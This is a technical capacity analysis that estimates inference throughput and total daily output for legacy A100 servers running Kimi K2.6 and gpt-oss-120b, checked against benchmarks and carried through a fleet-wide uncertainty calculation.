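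Reading 500 GB of weights takes 31 ms at the rated bandwidth and 102 ms at 30% efficiency. Each step gives every session one token, so if the server reads the whole model at every step, each session gets at most about ten tokens per second at 30% efficiency.

The published weights take 594 GB, but 500 GB is the better figure for this calculation. Epoch AI assumed 500 GB when it fitted the 30% efficiency, while actual 4-bit files are larger (wafer-ai's is about 590 GB). The fitted efficiency therefore already includes the time to read the extra data, and using 594 GB would count that time twice. A version that actually takes 500 GB might run up to 13% faster than calculated.

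Suppose 80 sessions each write 1,000 tokens with 25,000 tokens of context, of which 5,000 are new. Eighty sessions fit in memory only with a 500 GB version of the model. The server then has this work to do:

| Work for 80 sessions writing 1,000 tokens each | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights at every step | 500 TB | 102 s |
| Reading the sessions' caches at every step (8-bit cache) | 72 TB | 15 s |
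| Attention for 400,000 new input tokens | 20 quadrillion operations | 12 s |
| Fixed delay | 1,000 × 5 ms | 5 s |
| Total | | 134 s |

The weight arithmetic for the 400,000 new input tokens and 80,000 output tokens takes 19 seconds, well within the 102 seconds spent reading weights. Attention arithmetic during decode takes 10 seconds and overlaps with reading the cache.

The server writes 80,000 tokens in 134 seconds, or about 600 per second. Each session gets 7.5 tokens per second, and the server produces about 52 million tokens a day. With a 16-bit cache, it would have to read twice as much cache and would write about 540 tokens per second.

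Calculating at rated speeds, with no fixed delay, gives about 1,800 tokens per second, three times as many. If an A100 server ran at a fifth of its calculated speed, like the average InferenceX run, it would generate about 350 tokens per second.

Bandwidth efficiency affects output most. The server would write about 415 tokens per second at 20% efficiency and about 840 at 45%. Halving the compute efficiency would lower output by only about an eighth, to 530. The fixed delay matters little because each step takes more than 100 ms. Erdil's formula for communication delays gives under 1 ms per step for eight GPUs and 61 layers.

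The result also assumes that all eight cards work on every layer together and that each card holds only part of the cache. An operator could instead give each card a few consecutive layers, which would also avoid storing eight copies of the cache. The 80 sessions would then move through the cards in eight groups of ten, and each card would reread its weights for every group. Total output would fall to that of a single batch of ten sessions, or about 90 tokens per second if every step needed all the weights.

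### Small batches and unused experts

Kimi K2.6 has 384 routed experts in nearly every layer and uses eight of them for each token, so a small batch doesn't need all the weights. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MoESD*, give a formula for the share of experts that a step needs, which for this model is:

Share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 8/384)^n

Here n is the number of tokens in the step. Eight tokens need about 16% of the experts, 26 need 42%, 80 need 81% and 143 need 95%. The formula assumes that all experts are equally popular and that each token's experts are selected independently of other tokens' experts. Unequal popularity makes little difference in Kimi K2.5, according to measurements by Ranjan and colleagues. Four independently chosen tokens would need 31.0 experts per layer with equal popularity and 30.2 with the actual popularities.

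Chunked prefill cancels this saving. The worked example has five new input tokens for every output token, so a step for 80 sessions would process 480 tokens and use nearly every expert. To keep the saving, the operator has to run prefill in a few large steps and use the other steps only for decode, which means prefill no longer fits into time when the GPUs' arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

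The table compares the two approaches for Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens of context and an 8-bit cache. In the right-hand columns, prefill runs separately and each decode step reads only the experts it needs.

| Sessions | Whole model read: tokens/s per session | Whole model read: tokens/s per server | Needed experts only: tokens/s per session | Needed experts only: tokens/s per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
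| 8 | 9.1 | 73 | 35 | 280 |
| 26 | 8.6 | 220 | 15.5 | 400 |
| 52 | 8.0 | 420 | 9.8 | 510 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 600 | 7.6 | 610 |
| 159 | 6.2 | 990 | No gain | No gain |

At 80 sessions, separate prefill almost exactly offsets the saving. The saving matters for smaller batches, such as the 52 sessions that fit alongside the published weights. The right-hand columns are probably optimistic, because if the software spreads whole experts over the cards, the card that holds the most experts for a given step will delay the others.

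An operator who needs 35 tokens per second per session could run only about eight sessions, and the server's total output would be less than half of what it is with 80 sessions. At 10 tokens per second, the server could run about 50 sessions, for a total of 500 tokens per second. At 5 tokens per second, memory is the limit, because the server can hold only 159 sessions in the 500 GB version and each would still write 6.2 tokens per second.

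With Kimi K2.6, an A100 server runs out of memory before it reaches the flat part of Epoch AI's curve. Computing with the weights would take longer than reading them only above about 430 sessions, nearly three times as many as fit in memory. Going from 80 to 159 sessions raises total output by two thirds and slows each session by only a sixth. Freeing memory for more sessions is therefore one of the best ways to get more tokens from the server.

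### Longer contexts

Longer contexts reduce output because fewer sessions fit in memory and the server has to read more cache for each one. Attention for new input also takes longer, because each new token attends to more text. The figures below assume the 500 GB version, an 8-bit cache, 5,000 new input tokens per call (except in the row without reuse) and whole-model reads.

| Context per call | Sessions | Tokens/s per session | Tokens/s per server |
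|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80 | 8.6 | 690 |
| 25,000 | 80 | 7.5 | 600 |
| 25,000, with no cache reuse | 80 | 5.5 | 440 |
| 60,000 | 66 (all that fit) | 6.2 | 410 |
| 128,000 | 31 (all that fit) | 6.2 | 190 |

With a context of 128,000 tokens, close to the median for recent coding agents, the server generates about a third as many tokens per second as it does at 25,000. Nearly all of the drop comes from running fewer sessions at once.

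Losing the cache reduces output by only about a quarter. The server has to prefill 25,000 tokens per call instead of 5,000, but it can do the extra arithmetic with the model's weights while decode is reading memory, so only the additional attention work slows it down.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding reduces how often the server has to read the weights. A small draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the main model checks all of them in one step. It keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check, so a step can add several tokens to an answer instead of one. The checking needs more arithmetic, so the method helps only while bandwidth limits decode.

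Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple decode throughput at a given batch size. Because prefill doesn't get faster, Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times. Its figure of 640,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack includes this gain.

NVIDIA (2026) publishes a draft model for Kimi K2.6 called DFlash, which proposes eight tokens at a time. On a standard test set, each step added 3.54 tokens on average and 4.20 on coding tasks. With contexts of about 32,000 tokens, the average was 3.29. Using that last figure, the A100 server would need only 304 steps to write 1,000 tokens for each of the 80 sessions:

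| Work for 80 sessions writing 1,000 tokens each | Without drafts | With DFlash |
|---|---|---|
| Weight reading | 102 s | 31 s |
| Attention in decode | 15 s | 28 s |
| Attention for new input | 12 s | 12 s |
| Fixed delay | 5 s | 2 s |
| Total | 134 s | 72 s |
| Output tokens per second | 600 | 1,100 |

The gain is about 1.85 times, within Epoch AI's range. Attention in decode takes longer because the server checks nine tokens per session at each step and discards most of them. On an A100, which does arithmetic slowly, this wasted work offsets part of the time saved on reading weights.

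An A100 server may not achieve this, so 1,100 tokens per second is a high case. NVIDIA lists only Blackwell as supported hardware for DFlash and tested it on B200 chips. The draft model also needs its own GPU memory, which would leave less room for sessions.

The gains from speculative decoding and from unused experts can't be multiplied together, because draft tokens make each step use more experts. According to *XShare* (2026), eight requests with three draft tokens each put 32 tokens into a step, so the server needs many more experts than it would for eight tokens. With 80 sessions and DFlash, a step contains 720 tokens and uses nearly every expert.

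At smaller batches, the overhead is lower than this count suggests because consecutive tokens in one answer often use the same experts. Ranjan and colleagues found that four consecutive tokens in Kimi K2.5 used 23.3 different experts per layer on average, compared with 30.2 if each token's experts were chosen independently. They tested ten mixtures of experts, and many of the newer ones gained most from speculative decoding at or near a batch size of one. Huang and colleagues had instead found that the speedup in an older model with fewer, larger experts peaked at 2.29 times with a medium batch. An operator who needs fast agents could therefore use speculative decoding on a small batch of Kimi K2.6 sessions, though checking extra tokens would offset some of the saving from unused experts.

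### The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b

The smaller model generates up to ten times as many tokens per second. Its weights take up 65 GB, and with one copy spread over all eight cards, the server can read them in about 13 ms at 30% efficiency, compared with 102 ms for Kimi K2.6. Attention also takes less work because every second layer attends only to the last 128 tokens.

With 80 sessions, the server would write about 2,900 tokens per second, or 36 per session, which is fast enough for live use. Beyond about 350 sessions, doing arithmetic with the weights takes longer than reading them, so total output rises only from 5,800 tokens per second at 350 sessions to 6,100 at 620, when each session would get about 10. A 16-bit cache would lower total output at 620 sessions to about 3,800 tokens per second.

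Running a separate copy on each card is simpler but much slower. Each card must then read all 65 GB at every step for its own 31 sessions, which takes about 106 ms. The eight copies together would generate about 1,800 tokens per second.

Servers with 40 GB cards can run this model too. These cards have about three quarters of the memory bandwidth, and one copy of the model spread over eight of them would generate about 5,100 tokens per second for 550 sessions.

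The figures for gpt-oss-120b are less certain than those for Kimi K2.6, because Epoch AI fitted its efficiencies only to a model with a trillion parameters. A gpt-oss-120b step can be several times shorter, so delays between cards take up a larger share of it.

The table gives tokens per day for a constantly busy server, assuming it reads the whole model at every step.

| Model and setup on eight 80 GB A100s | Sessions | Tokens per second | Tokens per day |
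|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 as published, 16-bit cache | 26 | 215 | 19 million |
| Kimi K2.6 as published, 8-bit cache | 52 | 420 | 36 million |
| Kimi K2.6 compressed to 500 GB, 8-bit cache | 80 | 600 | 52 million |
| The same, with speculative decoding | 80 | 1,100 | 95 million |
| gpt-oss-120b, one copy per card, 8-bit cache | 248 | 1,800 | 150 million |
| gpt-oss-120b, one copy over all cards, 16-bit cache | 620 | 3,800 | 330 million |
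| gpt-oss-120b, one copy over all cards, 8-bit cache | 620 | 6,100 | 520 million |

For Kimi K2.6, 600 tokens per second is a reasonable central estimate, with a range from 215 to 1,100. An operator who uses Moonshot's file unchanged would probably be in the lower half of that range, and one who can compress the weights further or get a draft model working on A100s would be in the upper half.

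## Checking the calculation against measured systems

The estimate of 600 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 depends on efficiencies that Epoch AI fitted to newer chips, so it needs to be checked against measured server speeds. The most useful measurements cover newer chips running models of similar size, A100s running gpt-oss-120b, and one day of live traffic at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They support the estimate to within about a factor of two. They also suggest that the calculated speed for gpt-oss-120b, with one copy on each card, is too low.

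### A benchmark that counts agents

AA-AgentPerf replays recorded coding sessions on a server and measures how many the server can handle at once. Three open models, including Kimi K2.5, produced the sessions by fixing problems in public code repositories, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Requests range from about 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens. Their mean is about 27,000, close to the worked example's 25,000. The median output is about 150 tokens, much shorter than in the example (Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*).

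After each tool call, the benchmark's simulated agent pauses for a median of 1 second and at most 5 seconds. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues studied waited about 17 seconds per call on average. A simulated agent therefore keeps the server busier than a real one would.

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the lowest pass mark at launch required at least 20 tokens per second on three quarters of requests and a first token within 10 seconds on 95% of them. The test doubled the number of agents until the system failed, then narrowed the gap between the last pass and the first failure.

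The launch results covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. NVIDIA reports 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300 in a 72-GPU rack, at 30 tokens per second per agent. That speed is uncertain because Artificial Analysis set its minimum speeds at 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second, while NVIDIA's technical post lists 30, 100 and 300, and another NVIDIA post about the same results uses 20 and 60. The 1.4 may therefore be the count at 20 tokens per second, in which case an H200 would support fewer agents at 30.

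The figures are at least consistent with each other. NVIDIA also gives 2,600 agents per megawatt for the H200 and 61,400 for the GB300, which implies that each H200 drew about 540 watts and each GB300 about 940. Both are plausible for chips under load.

### Why the rack serves 41 times as many agents per chip

A GB300 has about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth of an H200 and twice the memory, far too little to explain a 41-fold gap. Most of the rest probably comes from spreading one copy of the model over more chips. At 4.25 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 850 GB, which is three quarters of the memory in a server with eight H200s but only 4% of that in a GB300 rack.

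Speed has a similar effect. At the 30% bandwidth efficiency used earlier, eight H200s need about 74 ms to read all the weights, which limits each session to about 14 tokens per second. To reach 30 tokens per second, the server must either use speculative decoding or run so few sessions that each step needs only some of the experts. The rack can read all the weights in about 5 ms, so it can run a very large batch and still keep each session fast. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes the same problem for the smaller DeepSeek-V3, which needs far more users than a conventional model to become efficient.

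Tuning may also explain part of the gap. NVIDIA supplied the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration and warned that the H200 might have more room for improvement.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the pass marks with a curve of total throughput against speed per agent and added models including Kimi K3. In SemiAnalysis's AgentX tests, published in August, Quilici and colleagues found that H200s could serve DeepSeek V4 to a small number of agents at a competitive cost. The H200s fell behind at high throughput because they had too little memory, and moving caches to ordinary memory caused unreasonable delays as the number of users grew. Among newer chips, the B300 has 1.5 times the memory of the B200, but an eight-GPU B300 server had room for about twice as many cached tokens, 43 million compared with 22 million.

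### Scaling the H200 result to an A100

An 80 GB A100 has about 0.42 times the memory bandwidth of an H200. Multiplying 1.4 agents per H200 by 0.42 gives about 0.6 per A100, or roughly five per eight-GPU server.

This is a rough ceiling for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second. The model doesn't fit in the 640 GB of an A100 server, so an operator would have to split it across servers. The A100 also lacks FP8 units, which would slow prefill.

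Kimi K2.6 is a fairer comparison because it does fit, and its weights take up about 30% less memory than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Adjusting for that difference raises the figure from five agents per server to about seven, close to the earlier calculation of eight sessions at 35 tokens per second. The match is partly luck, since the benchmark agents spend some of their time waiting for tools and the H200 set-up may not have been well tuned.

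Each A100 could run more agents if the agents ran more slowly. The calculated number of Kimi K2.6 sessions grew sixfold when the speed fell from 35 to 10 tokens per second. The same increase here would raise 0.6 agents per A100 to almost four.

A test of DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, allows a check at lower speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that each H200 processed 1,388 tokens per second, including input, when each user received 30 tokens per second. Each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so only a ninth of the total, about 154 tokens per second, was output. Eight H200s would therefore produce about 1,230 output tokens per second, enough for 41 sessions.

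Scaling by 0.42 gives an A100 server about 520 tokens per second, or 13 per session. The calculated value for Kimi K2.6 is 510 tokens per second with 52 sessions. DeepSeek R1's 8-bit weights are slightly too big for an A100 server, and slower prefill could lower the scaled figure by up to a fifth. This comparison is still the best available support for the calculated speed, because the two models read similar amounts of data at each step.

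### How far bandwidth scaling can be trusted

Comparisons between other chips show that scaling by memory bandwidth can be wrong by a factor of two or more. On gpt-oss-120b, a B200 processed 44,489 tokens per second (SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*) and an H100 processed 8,973 (SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*), both with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user. The B200 was about five times as fast with only 2.4 times the bandwidth. The speedup is closer to the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds, which matter more when the server has to prefill every prompt in full.

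An older chip therefore tends to do worse than its bandwidth suggests. Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, show the same pattern. NVIDIA's table of these results lists gpt-oss-120b only on Blackwell machines, and the slowest, with eight B200s, reached 93,071 tokens per second (NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*). Scaling one B200's share of that by bandwidth predicts about 2,800 tokens per second for an A100, but the best A100 result below is 1,674.

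Tests by small hosting companies are less reliable. One of them, Database Mart, sent 300 simultaneous requests to an A100 and an H100. The A100 was 15% faster than the H100 with a model of 8 billion parameters but only half as fast with one of 32 billion. The A100 is the older chip and has no hardware advantage that would explain the first result, so something other than the GPU probably limited the H100's speed in that test.

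### Measurements on A100s

The A100 measurements for gpt-oss-120b come from a benchmark website and a user's notes, not from peer-reviewed work. vLLM's *GPT OSS* states that the model runs on A100s without special settings. The website's test, *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025), used vLLM 0.11.0 with prompts of 128 to 2,048 tokens and up to 256 simultaneous requests.

The machine had two A100s, but the settings did not split the model between them, so it is unclear whether one card or both served the requests. The table therefore gives a calculated value for each case. The calculation uses Epoch AI's efficiencies and a 16-bit cache, and it assumes each step reads only the experts it needs, with each token using four of the 128 experts in each layer. Prompts are 2,048 tokens long and answers are up to 1,024.

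| Requests at once | Measured output tokens/s | Calculated, one card | Calculated, two cards sharing the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 63 | 63 |
| 8 | 406 | 210 | 310 |
| 32 | 937 | 365 | 550 |
| 64 | 1,455 | 530 | 730 |

The measured speeds are 1.3 to 2.7 times the calculated ones. With 64 requests, one card would have needed about 74% of its rated memory bandwidth to generate text that fast, and two cards about 54% each. Two cards seem more likely, since Ranjan and colleagues measured 45–49% for the expert code on an H100. According to a user's notes, copied by junuxyz, a single A100 generated almost 100 tokens per second for one request and more than 500 for 30 parallel requests. The calculation gives about 360 for 30 requests, so it is too low again.

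One probable reason is that Epoch AI's 30% includes time spent sending data between GPUs, which a model on a single card doesn't do. With a bandwidth efficiency of 54% to 74%, eight separate copies of gpt-oss-120b serving contexts of 25,000 tokens would write about 3,000 to 4,000 tokens per second, instead of the 1,800 calculated earlier. The correction doesn't apply to Kimi K2.6, because its eight cards have to exchange data for every token.

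Longer prompts reduced output even in this test. With 64 requests and answers of up to 512 tokens, total output fell from 1,402 tokens per second with 128-token prompts to 936 with 2,048-token prompts. Adding requests beyond 64 hardly raised throughput, and at 128 requests the average wait for the first token rose from 5 to 21 seconds.

### A day of DeepSeek's traffic

In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures from the servers behind its website, app and paid API (Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*). Each server held eight H800 GPUs. In 24 hours, the servers together received 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

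*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) gives a cost of $87,072 a day at $2 per GPU-hour, which implies an average of about 227 servers. Each server generated about 740 million tokens a day, or 8,600 per second. The daily figure is 14 times the 52 million calculated for an A100 server running Kimi K2.6.

Several differences explain the gap:

- DeepSeek spread each decode copy of the model over 18 servers, so the weights took up little of each server's memory and each server read only a small part of them at every step.
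- The average context during decode was 4,989 tokens, a fifth of the worked example's.
- Each output token came with only 1.6 new input tokens, compared with five in the example.
- The H800 has about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth of an A100 and can calculate in FP8.

DeepSeek's figures can also be used to test the formulas. At 21 tokens per second per user, a decode server writing 14,800 tokens per second was running about 700 sessions at once. Their caches would occupy about 250 GB at 16 bits, and reading them at 30% bandwidth efficiency would take 31 ms. Adding 5 ms for the weights and 5 ms of fixed delay gives 41 ms per token. The measured speed corresponds to about 48 ms, so the calculated time was about 15% too short.

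The formulas are less accurate for prefill. They predict that a server of eight H800s would process about 110,000 new input tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's profiling test reached 62,713 and its live service 32,206. If compute efficiency on an A100 were equally low, the 600 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 would fall to about 550 using the profiling figure or 440 using the live one.

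The arrangement of the servers matters much more. When LMSYS copied DeepSeek's method on 96 H100s, each decode server generated 22,282 tokens per second, 5.2 times as many as when the same hardware ran the model split over pairs of servers. An operator with 18 linked A100 servers could do something similar. In the earlier calculation, 80 sessions took 134 seconds to generate 1,000 tokens each, and reading Kimi K2.6's weights took 102 of those seconds. If the model were spread over 18 servers, reading the weights would take 6 seconds, and the weight arithmetic, at 19 seconds, would become the limit. Each server would then generate 1,000 tokens for each of its 80 sessions in about 51 seconds, or about 1,600 tokens per second.

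This works only with a fast network, because each server would have to send about 6 TB to the others in that time. Sending it would take about eight minutes through the 12.5 GB/s port on CoreWeave's A100 server, but only about 30 seconds through eight 200-gigabit ports, which NVIDIA's own A100 servers had. A cluster built for training could therefore reach perhaps 1,000 to 1,600 tokens per second per server, while a server on its own would stay near 600. The number of untracked A100s still in such clusters is unknown.

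### When calculation and measurement disagree

A measurement should replace the calculation when it comes from the same chip running a model of similar size, with long, mostly cached prompts and a steady load. No measurement above meets all of these conditions for Kimi K2.6 on A100s. The next best approach is to put the settings of the closest measurement into the formulas and correct the calculation by the ratio of the measured result to the calculated one, as with gpt-oss-120b.

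If the settings match and the measured speed is higher than the calculation predicts, the calculated speed is too low. A lower measured speed is weaker evidence of an error, since poor software may have slowed the chip. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers made the company's chips run DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times as fast within 26 days of the model's release. Engineers are unlikely to put that much work into software for running new models on A100s, so a low result from an ordinary A100 set-up may be close to what most operators would achieve.

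By this rule, 600 tokens per second remains the central estimate for Kimi K2.6. The range of 215 to 1,100 still applies to servers working alone, though a well-connected cluster could exceed it. The better estimate for gpt-oss-120b with one copy per card is 3,000 to 4,000 tokens per second.

Some quoted throughput figures are unsuitable as inputs to the formula. The warning signs are:

- The prompts are short. A speed measured with 2,048 input tokens is too high for an agent that rereads 25,000 or more at every step.
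- The total includes input. The H100's 8,973 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b contains only about 1,000 of output. Artificial Analysis now counts cached input too, which would turn the worked example's 600 tokens per second into 15,600.
- The figure is a peak. DeepSeek's live service reached about 80% of its profiling speed in decode and 51% in prefill.
- The figure covers decode servers only. DeepSeek's 14,800 tokens per second falls to 8,600 once the servers that handled prefill are included.
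- The unit of hardware is unclear. DeepSeek AI Insights gives the 14,800 as the speed of one H800, but the day's total only adds up if it is the speed of a server with eight.
- The source gives no speed per user or failure rate. In the A100 test, 256 simultaneous requests for long answers produced close to peak throughput, but more than 40% of the requests failed.

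## From one server to the whole fleet

Running Kimi K2.6, the legacy fleet could generate about 0.6 trillion output tokens a day. That is enough to run about 900,000 slow sessions at once, or to match about 240,000 people's working days on tasks the model can do. Running gpt-oss-120b, the fleet could generate about 7 trillion tokens a day. All the inputs to these figures except the load factor come from earlier sections.

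### Load factor and efficiency

Load factor is the share of the day a server is busy with agent work, and efficiency is how close its chips come to their rated speed while they are busy. A server can have a high load factor and low efficiency, as most servers that run language models around the clock do.

The calculated 600 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 already accounts for the server's efficiency. In the 134 seconds the server takes to write 1,000 tokens for each of 80 sessions, it does about 67 quadrillion operations. At its rated 16-bit speed it could have done 335 quadrillion, so its efficiency is about 20%. The load factor therefore covers only the hours when the server is idle or doing other work.

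Nobody appears to have measured a load factor for old GPUs that run agents. Bojie Li's essay *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support* (01.me, 2026) assumes 50% for commercial services, which keep spare capacity for peaks in demand. An operator with a queue of work for unattended agents has no such peaks and might reach 90%, losing time only to faults and restarts. But many of the 23,000 usable servers do other paid work today, and their owners may never give them over to agents entirely. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) assumes in one calculation that only 20% of new AI computing power will serve inference that earns revenue. That figure is a share of hardware rather than of hours, but it reduces the estimate in the same way. The load factors used here are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and they rest mostly on judgement.

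Confusing the two terms can lead to subtracting the same loss twice. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which could do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day at their rated 8-bit speed. Epoch AI uses 10²⁵ instead, because it assumes that the chips reach 5% to 30% of that speed. Multiplying this "utilization" by 600 tokens per second, which already reflects the chips' low efficiency, would count that loss twice. With the middle of the range, about 12%, the estimate of the fleet's output would be about eight times too low.

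The opposite mistake is to multiply the rated speed by a load factor but leave out efficiency, which would make the estimated output five times too high.

### The inputs

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s and A800s shipped | 1.4 million | 1.8 million | 2.9 million | Epoch AI's two sales estimates | Fair |
| Share usable, Kimi K2.6 | 1.3% | 10% | 40% | Five shares set by judgement | Weak |
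| Usable servers, Kimi K2.6 | 2,200 | 23,000 | 145,000 | The two rows above, eight chips per server | Weak |
| Usable servers, gpt-oss-120b | 7,400 | 46,000 | 207,000 | The same, with 40 GB cards included | Weak |
| Output tokens/s per server, Kimi K2.6 | 215 | 600 | 1,100 | Calculation, checked against newer chips | Fair |
| Output tokens/s per server, gpt-oss-120b | 1,800 | 3,500 | 6,100 | Calculation and small tests on A100s | Fair |
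| Load factor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Judgement, with 01.me's 50% in the middle | Weak |
| Output tokens per worker-equivalent per day | 0.8 million | 2.5 million | 8 million | GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | Fair for GPT-5, weak for other models |

The central figure of 2.5 million tokens is the geometric mean of 0.8 million and 8 million. A geometric mean suits a range this wide because it differs from each end by the same factor, here about 3.2. The small model's 3,500 tokens per second comes from tests with one copy per card. On servers with 40 GB cards, where one copy has to span all eight, the calculated speed is 5,100 tokens per second with an 8-bit cache and roughly half that with a 16-bit one. Since 3,500 lies between these speeds, it is a reasonable figure for both types of server.

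### The result for each model

For Kimi K2.6, the central estimate is:

23,000 servers × 600 tokens per second × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.6 trillion output tokens per day

| Central estimate (likely range) | Kimi K2.6 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per day | 0.6 trillion (0.1–1.9) | 7 trillion (1.6–21) |
| Open sessions at any moment | 0.9 million (0.15–3.1) | 8 million (1.5–24) |
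| Sessions writing at 30 tokens per second | 115,000 (25,000–390,000) | 2.3 million (0.5–7.4) |
| Worker-equivalents | 240,000 (30,000–1.2 million) | 2.8 million (0.4–13) |

The open sessions are those held in GPU memory. Each Kimi K2.6 server holds 80, each generating 7.5 tokens per second, and each gpt-oss-120b server holds about 350, each generating 10. The load factor applies to these counts too, so the table gives daily averages. If every owner ran agents in the same hour, the count would double.

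Operators could inflate the number of open sessions by storing idle caches in ordinary memory. Each server has room for about 2,150 Kimi K2.6 caches, so the fleet could keep about 25 million sessions open. But each session would average 0.28 tokens per second and take about an hour to write a 1,000-token reply.

At 30 tokens per second, an A100 server can run about ten Kimi K2.6 sessions. The range starts at five because scaling the H200's AA-AgentPerf result to the A100 gave five to seven agents per server. It ends at twenty, which would require speculative decoding. For gpt-oss-120b, the formulas give about 130 sessions on a server with 80 GB cards and 75 on one with 40 GB cards. The table uses 100, and the true number could easily be half or double that.

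The worker-equivalents for gpt-oss-120b are probably too high, because they assume the model needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5. That assumption is safer for Kimi K2.6. The figures for both models count working days supplied per calendar day, including weekends. An employee works five days in seven, so 240,000 worker-equivalents correspond to about 330,000 full-time jobs.

As a check on the arithmetic, one million A100s, all usable and always busy, would fill 125,000 servers. At 52 million tokens a day each, those servers would generate about 6.5 trillion Kimi K2.6 output tokens a day. The central estimate is about an eleventh of that, because it assumes 184,000 usable chips and halves their output to account for the load factor.

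### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying all the low values together gives about 1,000 worker-equivalents on Kimi K2.6, and multiplying all the high values gives about 15 million. Neither is a sensible forecast, because every error would have to push the total in the same direction.

The range in the table comes from combining the errors in logarithms, where multiplication becomes addition and independent errors add as squares:

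Combined factor = e^√(sum of (ln of each factor)²)

The lower end of the range for Kimi K2.6's tokens per day combines possible overestimates of three inputs. The server count could be too high by a factor of 2.8, the speed by 2.8 and the load factor by 2.5. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.04, 1.03 and 0.92, and their squares add up to 2.98. The square root is 1.73, and e^1.73 is about 5.6, so the lower end is 0.6 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 0.1 trillion. The same steps on the upper side give a factor of 3.2 and an upper end of 1.9 trillion. If each input's low and high values mark its 5th and 95th percentiles, the combined range covers roughly 90% of cases.

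A small simulation does the same job and copes better with lopsided ranges. A spreadsheet is enough:

1. For each input, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. If the number is negative, multiply it by ln(central ÷ low) ÷ 1.645. If it is positive, multiply it by ln(high ÷ central) ÷ 1.645.
3. Multiply the central value by e raised to the result.
4. Multiply the inputs together, dividing by tokens per worker-equivalent.
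5. Repeat 10,000 times and read off the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

Most of the inputs could fall further below their central values than they could rise above them, so the simulated median should be near 180,000 worker-equivalents, about a quarter below the product of the central values. The ends of the range hardly change, at about 27,000 and 1.1 million.

Both methods assume the inputs are independent, but some probably aren't. An operator skilled enough to get speculative decoding working on an A100 would probably also keep the server busy. If speed and load factor always moved together, the range for worker-equivalents would widen from 30,000–1.2 million to about 20,000–1.5 million. Context length also affects both tokens per second and the tokens an agent needs per task, so both figures should come from the same kind of work.

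### Which inputs matter most

The ranking below for Kimi K2.6 comes from changing one input at a time while holding the others at their central values. The last column shows each input's share of the total spread, measured as the squared logarithm of the ratio of its high value to its low value.

| Input | Lowest number of worker-equivalents | Highest number | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
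| Tokens per worker-equivalent | 74,000 | 740,000 | 39% |
| Tokens per second per server | 84,000 | 430,000 | 20% |
| Load factor | 94,000 | 420,000 | 17% |
| Share untracked | 120,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| Share with 80 GB | 140,000 | 330,000 | 5% |
| Chips shipped | 180,000 | 380,000 | 4% |
| Share in eight-GPU servers | 160,000 | 310,000 | 4% |
| Share that has not failed | 180,000 | 280,000 | 2% |
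| Share not scrapped or stored | 190,000 | 280,000 | 1% |

The number of chips shipped takes the most work to estimate but is among the least important inputs. Knowing it exactly would barely change the range, which would still be about 30,000 to 1.1 million. Knowing exactly how many tokens Kimi K2.6 needs for a day of human work would cut the ratio between the top and bottom of the range from about 41 to 18. Running the model on tasks with known human completion times would provide that number without access to the legacy fleet.

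The ranking of inputs depends on what is being estimated. The number of open sessions depends mainly on how many fit in memory, the load factor and the untracked share. Tokens per worker-equivalent has no effect on it.

The assumption that 80% of the context comes from cache has little effect on the server's estimated speed. Quilici and colleagues report cache rates above 95% in their agent workload. At 95%, the server would prefill 1,250 new tokens per call instead of 5,000, raising its speed from 600 to about 640 tokens per second.

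### Rerunning the estimate with other chips and longer contexts

The published version of Kimi K2.6 doesn't fit on a V100 server, so V100s add nothing to its total. For gpt-oss-120b, if the A100 shares also apply to the 650,000 V100s and half of those are 32 GB cards, the estimate is about 8,300 usable servers. By the same formulas, each server would generate about 1,400 tokens per second with a 16-bit cache. Together they would add 7% to gpt-oss-120b's total, but only if someone solves the problem of running the model in FP16.

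**With contexts of 128,000 tokens**, a Kimi K2.6 server would hold 31 sessions instead of 80 and write 190 tokens per second. The fleet's total would fall to about 0.19 trillion tokens a day, with about 360,000 open sessions. Under the formulas, gpt-oss-120b's output would fall by about three quarters. This case better represents agents that do long software tasks, unless their operators trim the context.

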